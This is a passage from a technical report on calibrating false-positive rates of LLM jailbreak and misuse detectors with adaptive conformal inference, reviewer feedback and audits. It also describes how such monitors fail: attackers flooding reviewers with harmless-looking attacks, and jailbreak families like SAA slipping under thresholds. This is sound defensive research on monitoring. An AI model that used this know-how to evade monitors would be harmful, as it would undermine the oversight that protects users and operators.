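|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 40 prompts | 1.6 | 0.50 points |
| 0.001 | 200 prompts | 8 | 0.22 points |
| 0.0001 | 2,000 prompts | 80 | 0.07 points |

For a large service, the smallest of these steps looks best. At a million benign prompts a day, 2,000 prompts arrive in about three minutes, and 80 extra false positives are few compared with the 10,000 that the target allows each day. It would also take 102 false positives in a row to switch the detector off. But the long-run bound is looser. It takes 9.9 million benign prompts to guarantee an average FPR within 0.1 points of the target in both directions, or about 101,000 to guarantee only that it isn't too high by more than that.

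Gibbs and Candès also prove a bound on the error at a single step. It assumes that the traffic switches between hidden states in a statistically stable way and that the probe and calibration set stay fixed. If Δ is the average change in the correct working level from one prompt to the next, the bound on the mean squared error of the FPR is smallest when

γ = √(2Δ).

The step should be larger when the traffic changes faster, but this is only a guideline because the operator doesn't know Δ.

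The bound is too loose for low targets. Suppose the correct level moves by one percentage point per 10,000 benign prompts, so Δ is 0.000001 and the best step is about 0.0014. Even in the most favourable case, the bound allows a typical error of 3.8 percentage points, while a detector that never flagged anything would be only one point away from a 1% target. The actual error would probably be much smaller, since the standard deviation formula gives about 0.26 points for this step size, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

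The choice of score also matters. When Gibbs and Candès changed the score in their stock test to one whose distribution varied more over time, the error rate swung much further from its target. A larger step reduced the swings only partly. This is a reason to remove predictable changes from a misuse detector's score before applying ACI, for example by calibrating separately for each language.

### How a useless detector can meet the guarantee

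As with the split conformal rule, flagging 1% of prompts at random would meet the long-run target but catch almost no attacks. ACI's proof uses only two facts about the detector: it flags nothing when the working level is below 0 and everything when the level is above 1. For example, a detector could flag every prompt whenever the level is 0 or higher. With a 1% target and γ = 0.005, flagging one benign prompt at level 0 lowers the level to −0.00495, and letting the next 99 pass brings it back to 0. This detector flags every hundredth benign prompt without using a score, and it satisfies the same bound as any probe, however accurate.

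A real probe is better than that, because a finite threshold still separates high scores from low ones, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that separation.

Bastani and colleagues raised the related criticism that ACI might get average coverage right without ever finding the correct working level. The level could swing from far too high to far too low, with the errors on one side offsetting those on the other. Gibbs and Candès (2023) discuss this criticism in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*.

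A daily pattern in the traffic can produce such swings. Suppose 10,000 benign prompts arrive overnight, all simple requests that score in the lowest third of the calibration set. None of them triggers a flag, so with γ = 0.005 the working level climbs from 1% to 51%. When ordinary traffic returns in the morning, the detector at first flags about half of all benign prompts, and it flags around 65 of the first 200 as the level comes down. By the end of the day, it has made about 100 extra false positives, which offset the 100 that the target allowed overnight. The daily average is therefore 1%, even though the false positive rate was much higher early in the morning.

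The operator can limit this with a cap on the working level. The sum in the proof works for any stretch of m benign prompts, and it shows that the number of false positives in that stretch is at most

αm + (level at the start)/γ + (1 − α).

With γ = 0.005 and the level capped at 2%, any 1,000 consecutive benign prompts contain at most 14 false positives. The cap removes the guarantee's lower bound on the FPR, because the level can no longer rise far enough to correct an FPR that is too low. An operator who cares mainly about false positives may accept that, but after benign scores fall, the threshold stays too high and the detector misses more attacks. A smaller step weakens the hourly limit. With γ = 0.0001 and the same cap, 1,000 benign prompts could contain up to 210 false positives.

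### Running several step sizes at once

Gibbs and Candès (2023) address the choice of step size with dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), which runs several copies of ACI side by side, each with its own step size and working level. The detector uses an average of these levels, weighted by each copy's recent performance.

To compare the copies, DtACI needs a measure of how far each level was from the right one. Let β_t be the working level at which the detector would just begin to flag benign prompt t, which is essentially the prompt's conformal p-value. The loss for a copy with level θ is

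α(β_t − θ) if θ is below β_t, so that the prompt passes, and

(1 − α)(θ − β_t) if θ is above β_t, so that the detector flags it.

This is called the pinball loss. With a 1% target, a level above β_t has 99 times the loss of a level the same distance below it. If β_t is 0.5%, a copy at 1% would have flagged the prompt and has a loss of 0.00495, while a copy at 0.2% would have let it pass and has a loss of 0.00003. The ACI update is a small step in the direction that reduces this loss.

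After each prompt, DtACI multiplies each copy's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is a positive constant, and then spreads a small share σ of the total weight evenly over all copies. This keeps every weight above zero, so a copy whose large step size was useless during a quiet month can quickly gain most of the weight when traffic changes. An earlier method, AgACI by Zaffran and colleagues, gives old losses about as much influence as new ones. In simulations by Gibbs and Candès, it adjusted more slowly than DtACI when the pace of change varied.

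The main theorem bounds how much DtACI's average loss exceeds that of a sequence of ideal levels, over any stretch of prompts of a length chosen in advance. With well-chosen constants, the bound is the sum of two terms. One shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the length, and the other grows with how much the ideal level moves. Gibbs and Candès set the constants for stretches of 500 prompts.

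To turn this into a statement about the FPR, we must also assume that the values β_t are not too thinly spread anywhere between 0 and 1 and that the FPR changes smoothly with the working level. DtACI keeps ACI's exact long-run guarantee only if η and σ shrink to zero over time, but shrinking them makes it slower to adapt. If η and σ stay constant, its long-run average can be slightly off target, though Gibbs and Candès found the bias too small to matter in their examples.

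A bound on the loss penalises swings that don't show up in the long-run average. The table gives the average loss of three rules on stable traffic with a 1% target, where β_t is uniform between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Average FPR | Average loss | Excess over the best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed working level of 1% | 1% | 0.00495 | 0 |
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0.00500 | 0.00005 |
| Flag everything 1% of the time and nothing otherwise | 1% | 0.00990 | 0.00495 |

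The third rule has a perfect average FPR but twice the loss of the first, so a strong enough bound on the loss would rule it out. However, flagging nothing barely increases the pinball loss, which is almost as low at a level of 0% as at 1%.

The theorem's bound is much too large to rule out either detector over a short stretch. One of its terms is at least 4/√n for a stretch of n benign prompts. For 500 prompts that is 0.18, or 36 times the loss of the best fixed level. Ruling out the all-or-nothing detector requires this term to fall below 0.00495, which takes more than 650,000 benign prompts. Ruling out the detector that flags nothing takes 6.4 billion. DtACI may do far better than its worst case, but an operator with a 1% target can't rely on the theorem for any particular hour.

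The step sizes in the published experiments, which range from 0.001 to 0.128, would also have to change. At the largest step size, one false positive lowers the working level by almost 13 percentage points.

Bastani and colleagues' method deals more directly with errors cancelling out. It chooses from a grid of levels and requires the right error rate for each one separately. If the detector used a certain level for 50,000 benign prompts, it should have flagged about 1% of them. The all-or-nothing detector fails this test at both of its levels. Gibbs and Candès found that the method worked well on stable simulated data but adapted poorly to changes.

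None of these methods rules out random flagging, because each is judged only against other thresholds for the same scores. If the probe assigned each prompt a random score, a fixed level of 1% would still have the lowest possible loss for those scores and the right error rate at the only level it uses.

### Steps that shrink over time

With a fixed step, the threshold never settles, even if the traffic does. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove this for a close relative of ACI that moves the score threshold q_t directly:

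q_{t+1} = q_t + η_t(err_t − α).

A false positive raises the threshold and a pass lowers it, and η_t is the step size at prompt t. If the step size is constant, the threshold will infinitely often be low enough to flag everything and infinitely often high enough to flag nothing, even when the prompts are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. The theorem doesn't give a frequency, and with a low target FPR and small steps, it could take extremely long to reach a threshold that flags everything. But the theorem does show that with a constant step size, there is no point after which the FPR stays at the target.

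Shrinking the steps over time, for instance in proportion to t^(−0.6), solves this. The steps must shrink fast enough for the noise to die out but slowly enough for the threshold to reach any value, which formally means that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. If the prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the scores have a continuous distribution, and only one threshold gives the target FPR, then the threshold converges to that value and the FPR at each moment converges to the target. This is a much stronger result than a correct average, and the all-or-nothing detector doesn't satisfy it.

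For arbitrary traffic, only a long-run guarantee remains. If scores lie between 0 and B, the average FPR after T benign prompts is within

(B + η_1) / (η_T T)

of the target. Probe scores already lie between 0 and 1, so B is 1. The last step η_T appears in the denominator, so smaller steps weaken the bound. With steps of exactly t^(−0.6), guaranteeing an average within 0.1 points takes about 180 million benign prompts, compared with 201,000 for a constant step of 0.005.

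Small steps also make the rule slow to adapt to a late change. By the millionth benign prompt, the step is down to 0.00025. If a new group of users then requires a threshold 0.05 higher, the detector has to make about 200 false positives to reach it. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow the operator to reset the step to a larger value whenever traffic seems to have changed, which requires a way to detect the change. They prove that the long-run guarantee still holds if resets are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too fast.

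This rule moves the score threshold instead of the working level, so its behaviour also depends on how the scores are spread out. Because many probes give most prompts scores very close to 0 or 1, a step of 0.005 could move the threshold past a large share of the benign prompts in one part of the range and past none in another. ACI's working level refers to ranks in the calibration set, so stretching or squeezing the score scale doesn't affect it.

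### Recomputing the old scores

ACI and its successors mostly change how the threshold responds to errors. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, instead change the calibration scores for models that keep learning as data arrive. The usual online methods compute each calibration score with the model available at the time, so after a shift the calibration set contains many errors from outdated models. The threshold can stay wrong until newer scores replace them.

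The method recomputes every score in a recent window after each new observation. The score for a past case measures how far its known outcome is from what the current model would predict if trained without that case. Leaving the case out avoids the optimistic scores that result from testing a model on its own training data. An ACI-type rule then sets the working level.

Refitting the model once for every past case would be far too slow. Jun and Ohn avoid this by using models, such as kernel ridge regression, whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs. For these models, a formula gives the prediction for each left-out case without refitting, so the computation per step grows with the square of the window size instead of its fourth power.

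The update rule is the same as ACI's, so the same long-run guarantee holds. Jun and Ohn show faster recovery in experiments but have no theorem about how long recovery takes.

If the probe and the language model are both unchanged, old prompts keep the same scores and don't need recomputing. After a model update, rescoring the stored prompts once is enough. The method could help an operator who retrains the probe continually, but the shortcut is exact for a probe that fits the labels by ridge regression, and not for the usual linear probe, which uses logistic regression. The operator would also need a larger window than the 250 cases in the experiments, because a 0.1% target requires at least 999 calibration prompts.

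### No test on an activation probe

Research on ACI for misuse detection has hardly begun. Leong tested weighted conformal prediction on safety classifiers but mentions ACI only as future work. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes earlier uses of conformal prediction with language models as offline.

The closest experiment is in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026), which includes ACI as a baseline on a collection of safety prompts. Its classifier sorts prompts into 14 classes using their text rather than the hidden states of the model that answers the user. The paper measures how often a set of possible labels contains the true one, rather than the share of benign prompts that a detector flags.

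Other studies use some of the same methods for different purposes. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) compute conformal p-values from hidden states to test whether a stream of attacks comes from a known jailbreak method. They average the evidence over the last ten prompts and raise an alarm if the average stays high for three steps in a row, but they fix the alarm threshold before the stream begins. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) updates a probe's weights while a language model reasons, to judge the quality of the model's answers. Piet and colleagues retrain their jailbreak detector on its own predictions as traffic drifts, which changes the scores but not the threshold rule.

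The published tests of ACI and its successors use data such as stock prices, election results, electricity prices and COVID-19 case counts, so they can't show how the method would perform on a misuse detector. Gibbs and Candès, for example, had one observation per trading day or per county, learned every outcome, and aimed for an error rate of 10%. A relevant test would run a probe on benign prompts in the order users sent them, with a target of 1% or lower, and report the FPR and detection rate both hourly and overall. With 1,000 benign prompts in an hour, chance alone gives the measured FPR a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so even this test could reveal only fairly large hourly errors at a 1% target.

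## What can the update learn when most prompts are never labelled?

Operators have labels for far fewer prompts than the ACI rule seems to need. Reviewers may check flagged prompts, but they almost never read the prompts that passed, and their verdicts arrive late and are sometimes wrong. If reviewers judge every flag correctly, the rule still keeps the average FPR very close to its target. Reviewing only a random sample of flags works nearly as well and takes much less effort. Reviewers' mistakes are more dangerous, because during a heavy attack they can use up the whole false-positive budget. Three methods from 2026 handle limited feedback in online conformal prediction, but only one fits the feedback from reviewed flags, and for a single threshold it reduces to a rule much like ACI.

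### What reviewing every flag achieves

A prompt that passes is not a false positive, whether it is benign or an attack, so the operator can record err_t = 0 without reading it. The operator only has to review flagged prompts, recording err_t = 1 if the prompt is benign and skipping the update if it is an attack.

The only mistake in this procedure is that missed attacks count as benign prompts that passed. Suppose there are M missed attacks for every B benign prompts. In the long run, the rule keeps false positives at a share α of all the prompts it counts, so

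false positives = α(B + M), and FPR = α(1 + M/B).

If the target is 1% and missed attacks equal 2% of benign prompts, the FPR settles at 1.02%. The FPR would double only if there were as many missed attacks as benign prompts. If only one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the effect is too small to measure.

This shortcut works because ACI needs only the number of false positives. Other methods also use the scores of benign prompts that passed. For instance, an operator who keeps a rolling calibration set has to know which of the passed prompts were benign. Treating them all as benign adds missed attacks to the set, and many of these may score just below the threshold.

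Suppose benign scores fall, so that only five of 10,000 benign prompts score above the threshold, while 200 attacks score just below it. The top 1% of these 10,200 prompts then consists of the five benign prompts and 97 attacks. A threshold recomputed from this set would barely move, and the FPR would stay near 0.05% although the target allows 1%. If ACI runs on the contaminated set, its working level rises until the detector flags 1% of benign prompts, which happens at a level of about 3%. The long-run average FPR still meets the target, but the detector takes longer to reach it.

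### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers can mistake a flagged attack for a benign prompt, and these mistakes increase with the number of attacks. Suppose an automated campaign produces 25 flagged attacks for every 100 benign prompts, and reviewers judge 5% of those attacks benign. That adds 1.25 apparent false positives per 100 benign prompts, which is more than a 1% target allows. The update then raises the threshold even if the detector never flags a benign prompt.

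It stops climbing only when enough attacks pass. If F is the number of flagged attacks and e is the share that reviewers judge benign, the long-run balance is

FPR = α(1 + M/B) − (1 − α) × e × F/B.

The FPR can't be negative, so in this example the detector can flag at most 84% of the attacks, however well the probe separates them from benign prompts. An attacker could lower this limit by sending many attacks that look harmless to reviewers. If only one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the same 5% error rate adds just 0.0005 apparent false positives per 100 benign prompts.

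Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and label a flagged benign prompt as an attack, so the rule doesn't count it as a false positive. If they do this for 20% of flagged benign prompts, the FPR rises from 1% to about 1.25%. This increase doesn't grow with the number of attacks.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) analyses a closely related case, in which some errors are reported as correct outcomes and some correct outcomes as errors. It bounds the resulting bias by the difference between the numbers of false error reports and hidden errors, plus a term for the threshold drift that wrong updates can cause. Equal numbers of the two mistakes largely cancel out. They can't cancel in the campaign example, because a detector that meets its target makes only one false positive per 100 benign prompts, too few to offset 1.25 misjudged attacks.

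Wang and colleagues tested image classification with a 10% error target and randomly reversed some of the reports of whether a prediction was correct. The ordinary update then made far fewer errors than the target allowed, but its sets of possible labels were much larger. At that target, correct outcomes are about nine times as common as errors, so random reversals create more false reports of errors than they hide real errors.

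Two proposed repairs each brought coverage back to its target in that test. The first ignores reports that cannot be true given the current threshold. It adds little for a misuse detector, because a detector that flags nothing gives reviewers no flags to misjudge. The second estimates how often reports are wrong and corrects for the errors. To make this estimate, it sets aside some rounds in which it accepts everything or nothing, so the true outcome is certain. With a 1% target and 1,000 such rounds, a misuse detector would let 990 prompts through unchecked.

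An operator can measure reviewers' errors more safely by slipping known attacks into the review queue. If reviewers never misjudge benign flags, then

true false positives = (flags judged benign − e × all flags) / (1 − e).

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 benign prompts, along with 25,000 attacks. If reviewers mistake 5% of the flagged attacks for benign prompts, they judge 2,250 flags benign, and the formula recovers the correct number of false positives: (2,250 − 1,300)/0.95 = 1,000. But if the real error rate is 6% and the operator still assumes 5%, the formula gives 1,263, so the correction depends on an accurate estimate of e. A second review of the flags judged benign may work better. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, only 0.25% of flagged attacks would get past both. In practice the share would be higher, because an attack that fools one reviewer is more likely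 to fool another.

### How many flags need a review?

If a service receives a million benign prompts and 100 attacks a day, a detector with a 1% false-positive target that catches every attack produces about 10,100 flags a day. At one minute each, reviewing them all takes about 168 hours, which is a day's work for 21 people.

The operator can instead review a random share r of the flags and give each one more influence:

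- A passed prompt raises the working level by γα, as before.
- A reviewed flag that turns out to be benign lowers it by γ(1 − α)/r.
- A confirmed attack or an unreviewed flag leaves it unchanged.

With r = 10%, reviewers see one false positive in ten, and the update counts each one ten times, so the average effect is the same as with full review. The flags to review have to be chosen at random, because reviewers who looked only at the highest-scoring ones would see mostly attacks and undercount the false positives.

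The guarantee becomes slightly weaker, because it now holds on average over the random choice of reviews instead of for every sequence. The expected number of false positives exceeds a share α of the counted prompts by at most

α_1/γ + (1 − α)/r.

The level also becomes noisier. On stable traffic, its standard deviation is about √(γα/(2r)). An operator who reviews a tenth as many flags can therefore keep the same noise by making the step ten times smaller, but the detector then adapts more slowly. The table shows this trade-off for the example service, where the time constant is again for a shift that makes the FPR five times the working level.

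| Share of flags reviewed | Reviews per day | Step size γ | Standard deviation of FPR | Time constant | Limit on expected extra false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,100 | 0.0001 | 0.07 points | 3 minutes | 101 |
| 10% | 1,010 | 0.0001 | 0.22 points | 3 minutes | 110 |
| 10% | 1,010 | 0.00001 | 0.07 points | 29 minutes | 1,010 |
| 1% | 101 | 0.00001 | 0.22 points | 29 minutes | 1,099 |
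| 1% | 101 | 0.000001 | 0.07 points | 4.8 hours | 10,099 |

The target allows 10,000 false positives a day, so even the limit in the last row is about one extra day's worth over the detector's lifetime. About 100 reviews a day, less than two hours' work, can therefore hold the average FPR near 1% if adapting to a shift in half an hour is fast enough. A smaller service would need to review a larger share of its flags to adapt as quickly. Skalse and colleagues list two earlier methods for feedback that arrives only on some rounds, both with coverage guarantees for adversarial sequences.

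### Late verdicts

These time constants assume that reviewers respond immediately. If verdicts take an hour, the example service handles about 42,000 benign prompts between a false positive and its verdict. The long-run average still reaches the target, because the update eventually uses every verdict. But the limit on extra false positives grows by almost one for each false positive still waiting for a verdict.

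Delay can also make the FPR swing. The rule keeps lowering the level in response to old false positives after the threshold is already high enough, then overcorrects in the other direction. By a standard result for delayed feedback, the swings die out on stable traffic only if γ times the delay, counted in benign prompts, is below about 1.6. The product has to be below about 0.37 to avoid any overshoot. With γ = 0.0001 and a one-hour delay, it is 4.2, so the FPR would keep swinging even if the traffic never changed. Preventing overshoot at that delay would require γ below about 0.000009.

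An operator could avoid most of the delay by immediately counting every flag as a false positive and reversing the update if the reviewer finds an attack. With 100 attacks among 10,100 flags, few updates would need reversing. But at γ = 0.0001 and a working level of 1%, a burst of about 100 flagged attacks would switch the detector off until the reviewer's verdicts arrived.

### Methods designed for partial feedback

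Several recent methods are judged by regret, which is the total loss of an online method minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. For a detector, the choices could be a grid of thresholds. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round shrinks to zero. With a regret of T^(2/3), for example, the average is 0.01 per round after a million rounds and 0.001 after a billion.

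**Labels only after a correct prediction.** *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) studies a method that outputs a set of possible labels and learns the true label only if the set contains it. Otherwise it learns only that the set was wrong. Reviewing flagged prompts gives nearly the reverse feedback, because a set that contains the true label corresponds to a benign prompt that passes, and a misuse detector's operator gets no label for that prompt.

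The algorithm gives each threshold on a grid a probability of being chosen and raises the probabilities of thresholds that do well. When the true label is revealed, the algorithm can calculate how every threshold would have done. When the label stays hidden, the chosen threshold has failed, and so would every threshold that gives a smaller set. The guarantee holds even against an adversary who reacts to the algorithm's earlier choices, as a jailbreaker might.

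The guarantee limits only how often the set is wrong, which would correspond to the FPR if every round were a benign prompt. It doesn't stop the method from accepting too many labels. With a 1% target, an error has a loss of about 0.99 and a correct set about 0.02, plus a penalty for set size that shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows. Accepting every label never causes an error, so it has almost the lowest possible loss. Keeping regret low therefore pushes the error rate towards zero instead of 1%, which for a misuse detector means flagging nothing.

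The published tests had much looser targets. On ImageNet, with a 15% target, the error rate approached the target on both stable and changing data. On aircraft wing noise measurements, with a 10% target, the error rate stayed below the target, and the method gave larger prediction sets than a competitor that saw every label. With 200 thresholds and a 1% target, one term of the theoretical bound would take about 17 billion rounds to fall below 0.1 percentage points.

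*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs much less information. It chooses a set of options, such as which drivers a ride-sharing company should contact, and observes only whether the set contained a success and what it cost. For a misuse detector, a success is a benign prompt that passes, so the success rate the method controls is one minus the FPR. Reviewed flags provide this information, apart from the small error due to missed attacks.

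The main algorithm applies the ACI update to the weight the method gives to a success relative to the loss. It keeps the success rate on target for any sequence. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, it also keeps the total loss close to that of the best policy. For a misuse detector, though, the natural loss is a missed attack, which the operator doesn't observe. The bound on the extra loss also grows as the target success rate approaches 100%. At 99% it is 20 times as large as at the 80% used in most of the experiments.

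A simpler version, the constant-step rule that Angelopoulos and colleagues studied, moves the threshold directly after each success or failure and doesn't need to observe the cost. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the step is 1/√T, where T is the number of benign prompts, the average FPR is within about 0.1 percentage points of the target after a million benign prompts. Their bound on cost again requires independent data from one distribution, and it doesn't transfer directly to a detector whose benign prompts and attacks arrive separately.

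Gollapudi and colleagues also show why an operator shouldn't put a floor under ACI's working level. A floor of 0.1%, for example, is meant to keep the detector switched on. But if benign scores have risen so much that the detector still flags 3% of benign prompts at that level, the FPR stays at 3% for as long as the shift lasts, because the rule no longer tracks the excess. In one of their simulations, an option that had always succeeded then failed for 500 rounds. A version of the method with limits on its internal state kept choosing that option and never made up for the failures, while the version without limits switched to an option that was certain to succeed and returned to its target.

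**Requesting labels.** In each round, the method of Skalse and colleagues either makes a prediction or requests a label, but not both. Over T rounds, it requests labels at random at a rate of T^(−1/3) and uses them to estimate how every threshold on a grid would have performed. If it requests a label on 5% of rounds, it gives each label a weight of 20. No method in this setting can improve on regret of order T^(2/3) by more than a constant factor.

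In this protocol, the reviewer replaces the detector on randomly chosen prompts, which differs from a setup where the reviewer checks the detector's flags. The protocol does provide labels for prompts on both sides of the threshold. The theorem assumes the whole sequence of prompts is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover attackers who change their prompts after seeing what gets through.

The method controls how often a set of labels contains the true one, and it counts each round in which it requests a label as a failure. It cannot achieve a 1% error rate in streams of fewer than a million prompts, because requesting labels alone takes up at least 1% of the rounds. A million prompts would require about 10,000 labels, roughly as many as reviewing every false positive. Only about 100 of those labels would be for benign prompts in the top 1% of scores, where the threshold lies. Reviewing 1%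 of the flags provides about as many such labels for a hundredth of the work.

In the test on safety prompts, the researchers trained the classifier on ordinary prompts, then ran the method on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 adversarial rewrites. The method requested labels for about 5% of them. ACI, which used every label, produced modestly smaller sets at the same coverage. With 64 thresholds and a coverage setting of 75%, the method's coverage on the adversarial prompts was 72%, but the theorem guaranteed only about 48%.

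When labels arrive late, Skalse and colleagues suggest running several copies of the method in rotation, so that each copy receives its label before its next turn. If labels can take up to 1,000 rounds to arrive, this requires 1,000 copies and makes the regret bound ten times larger. The operator also has to know the longest possible delay.

### Checking prompts that passed

Reviewers can estimate how many attacks the detector misses by auditing a random sample of passed prompts, and it takes little work to confirm that these attacks barely affect the FPR. If reviewers find no attacks in a sample of 1,000, the operator can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.3% of all passed prompts. By the formula for missed attacks, the long-run FPR is then at most about 1.003% instead of 1%.

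*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses audits to set the threshold itself. The detector looks for inputs unlike a model's training data, such as a brain scan showing a disease the model never learned. Vishwakarma et al. call such an input a false positive when it passes as normal, so the rate they control corresponds to the share of attacks a misuse detector misses, not to its FPR.

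Experts review every flagged input and a random 20% of those that pass. Each unfamiliar input they find among the passed ones counts five times, which makes the estimated miss rate correct on average for every threshold. The method adds a safety margin that holds for all thresholds and all times at once, and picks the threshold that flags the fewest inputs while keeping the estimate plus the margin within 5%. If the distributions don't change, the theorem guarantees with high probability that the miss rate stays within its target at all times after the experts have identified enough unfamiliar inputs.

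Until the method has enough data to set a threshold, experts have to review every input. In simulations, this phase lasted for 1,770 inputs when 20% were unfamiliar and 14,167 when 2.5% were, or about 354 unfamiliar inputs in each case. If attacks make up one prompt in 10,000, collecting 354 of them would mean reviewing about 3.5 million prompts.

The theorem doesn't cover changing data. For this, Vishwakarma and colleagues tested estimates based only on recent unfamiliar inputs. These detected changes sooner but made the threshold less precise. They also tried restarting the method after each detected change, which means going back to reviewing everything. A later method, *ASAT* (2025), updates the score as well as the threshold, but it assumes the experts make no mistakes and needs a separate way to detect changes.

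An operator can make audits more efficient by sampling more of the prompts just below the threshold. On the example service, reviewing 10% of the 40,000 highest-scoring passed prompts and 0.1% of the other 950,000 takes about 4,950 reviews a day. Each attack found counts as ten in the high-scoring group and as 1,000 in the rest, so a single low-scoring attack can change the estimate completely. Uniform audits are even worse when attacks are rare. If the detector misses half of the service's 100 daily attacks, reviewers have to read about 200,000 randomly chosen passed prompts to find ten of them.

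## What happens to jailbreak detection when the false-positive rate is held?

An operator calculates a conformal threshold from benign prompts alone, so the false-positive guarantee can hold even if the detector misses every jailbreak. If benign scores have risen, the operator must raise the threshold to restore the guarantee, and the detector then misses every attack that scores between the old threshold and the new one. In one set of tests, this cut a linear probe's average detection rate by 20 to 36 percentage points at a 5% false-positive target. At a 1% target, no detector that reads a model's internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average. An operator can try to limit missed attacks instead, but that requires either known attacks that resemble future ones or strong assumptions about the traffic.

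### The price of a correct threshold

A threshold set on curated Dolly prompts gave the linear probe far too many false positives. The table shows how the probe's detection rate changed when Tehabsim and colleagues replaced that threshold with one set on real users' ToxicChat prompts. Each figure is an average over twelve jailbreak families, such as translations into Zulu, persuasive rewordings and prompts refined by another language model.

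| Model | Dolly threshold, 5% target | ToxicChat threshold, 5% target | ToxicChat threshold, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The high detection rates in the first column depended on more false positives than the operator had agreed to. On Llama-2, the Dolly threshold flagged 19.8% of benign ToxicChat prompts, while the 5% ToxicChat threshold flagged 4.0%. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the Dolly threshold produces about 2,080 false flags for each attack caught, and the 5% ToxicChat threshold produces about 570. A 1% target reduces this to about 330, but the probe then misses nearly two-thirds of the attacks.

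When benign scores have fallen, restoring the target false-positive rate lowers the threshold and improves detection. This happened with HiddenDetect on Mistral, where the threshold set on Dolly had flagged only 2.6% of ToxicChat prompts. Recalibration raised the detection rate from 3.7% to 9.4%, which is still very poor.

At the 1% false-positive target, the linear probe on Llama-3 caught 41.6% of attacks, the best result of any internal detector. MTK, which uses a prompt's nearest neighbours, had the highest average AUROC on that model, 0.962 against the probe's 0.938, but caught only 17.4% of attacks. AUROC is therefore a poor guide to which detector works best at a strict threshold.

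Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have the same problem. Their thresholds are usually set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, and Vishwakarma and colleagues note that on a standard benchmark, detectors with such thresholds also accepted 60% to 96% of unfamiliar ones.

Tehabsim and colleagues used published jailbreaks and assumed an attacker who does not try to evade the detector. An attacker who optimises prompts against the probe would probably evade detection more often.

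### When two percentage points decide everything

Averages over twelve jailbreak families hide how abruptly detection can change within one family. SAA jailbreaks combine a harmful request with a fixed template and an optimised string of characters. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of benign prompts. At a slightly lower threshold that flagged 7.6% of benign prompts, MTK caught every SAA prompt. The lower threshold flagged 11 more of the 500 benign test prompts.

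SAA prompts are so similar that their scores fall in a narrow range, which here lay just below the 5% threshold. MTK's AUROC for the family was 0.942. If benign and SAA scores had both been normally distributed with the same spread, that AUROC would imply a detection rate of about 73% at the stricter threshold, compared with the observed 11.4%.

Small changes in the threshold therefore matter a lot for this family. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% target, the choice of calibration set alone gives the realised FPR a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Two operators who follow the same correct procedure could end up on opposite sides of the jump.

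Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) could repeatedly move the detector between catching SAA prompts and missing most of them. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.005, each false positive lowers the working level by 0.475 points. Suppose the level equals the FPR and stands at 7.6%. Five false positives in a row would lower it to about 5.2%, and the detector would go from catching every SAA prompt to missing about nine in ten, even though it would still flag some prompts. The level would return to 7.6% only after 95 benign prompts without a false positive.

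A smaller step size would make the threshold steadier but would not help detect SAA prompts. At a step size of 0.0001, the level would have a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points around 5% on stable traffic, so the detector would consistently miss most SAA prompts. An operator who tests known families at several thresholds can at least find such jumps in detection and decide whether the improvement justifies two more percentage points of false positives.

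For other detectors, no acceptable threshold would have worked. The linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.586 on SAA prompts, barely better than guessing, and caught none of them at either target. Windowed perplexity, which only measures how improbable the text is, caught all SAA prompts on three of the four models even at the 1% target, but it did badly on most families written in fluent language. An operator could run it alongside a probe, but the two would have to split the false-positive target. Giving each a target of 0.5% guarantees that together they flag at most 1% of benign prompts on average.

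### A separate threshold for every prompt

If a single threshold treats some harmless prompts unfairly, a detector could instead set one for each prompt. Punjabi (2026), in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, calls this Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration (PCC). It assumes that a benign prompt is exchangeable with its paraphrases, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. With nine paraphrases, a benign prompt would have the highest of the ten scores 10% of the time. Flagging a prompt only when it outscores all nine would give an FPR of at most 10%, regardless of the classifier. A 1% target would require 99 paraphrases.

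Punjabi tested five safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service, on 150 harmless prompts designed to look harmful. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged 5–92% of harmless paraphrases. PCC narrowed that range to 11–23%, but the detection rate on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

These false-positive rates are unlikely under an exact guarantee at a low target. If the target was 10%, chance could easily explain a rate of 11% but is very unlikely to explain 23%, even if the 23% came from only half of the 150 prompts. A rate of 23% is compatible with the guarantee only if the target was close to 20%, which few operators would accept.

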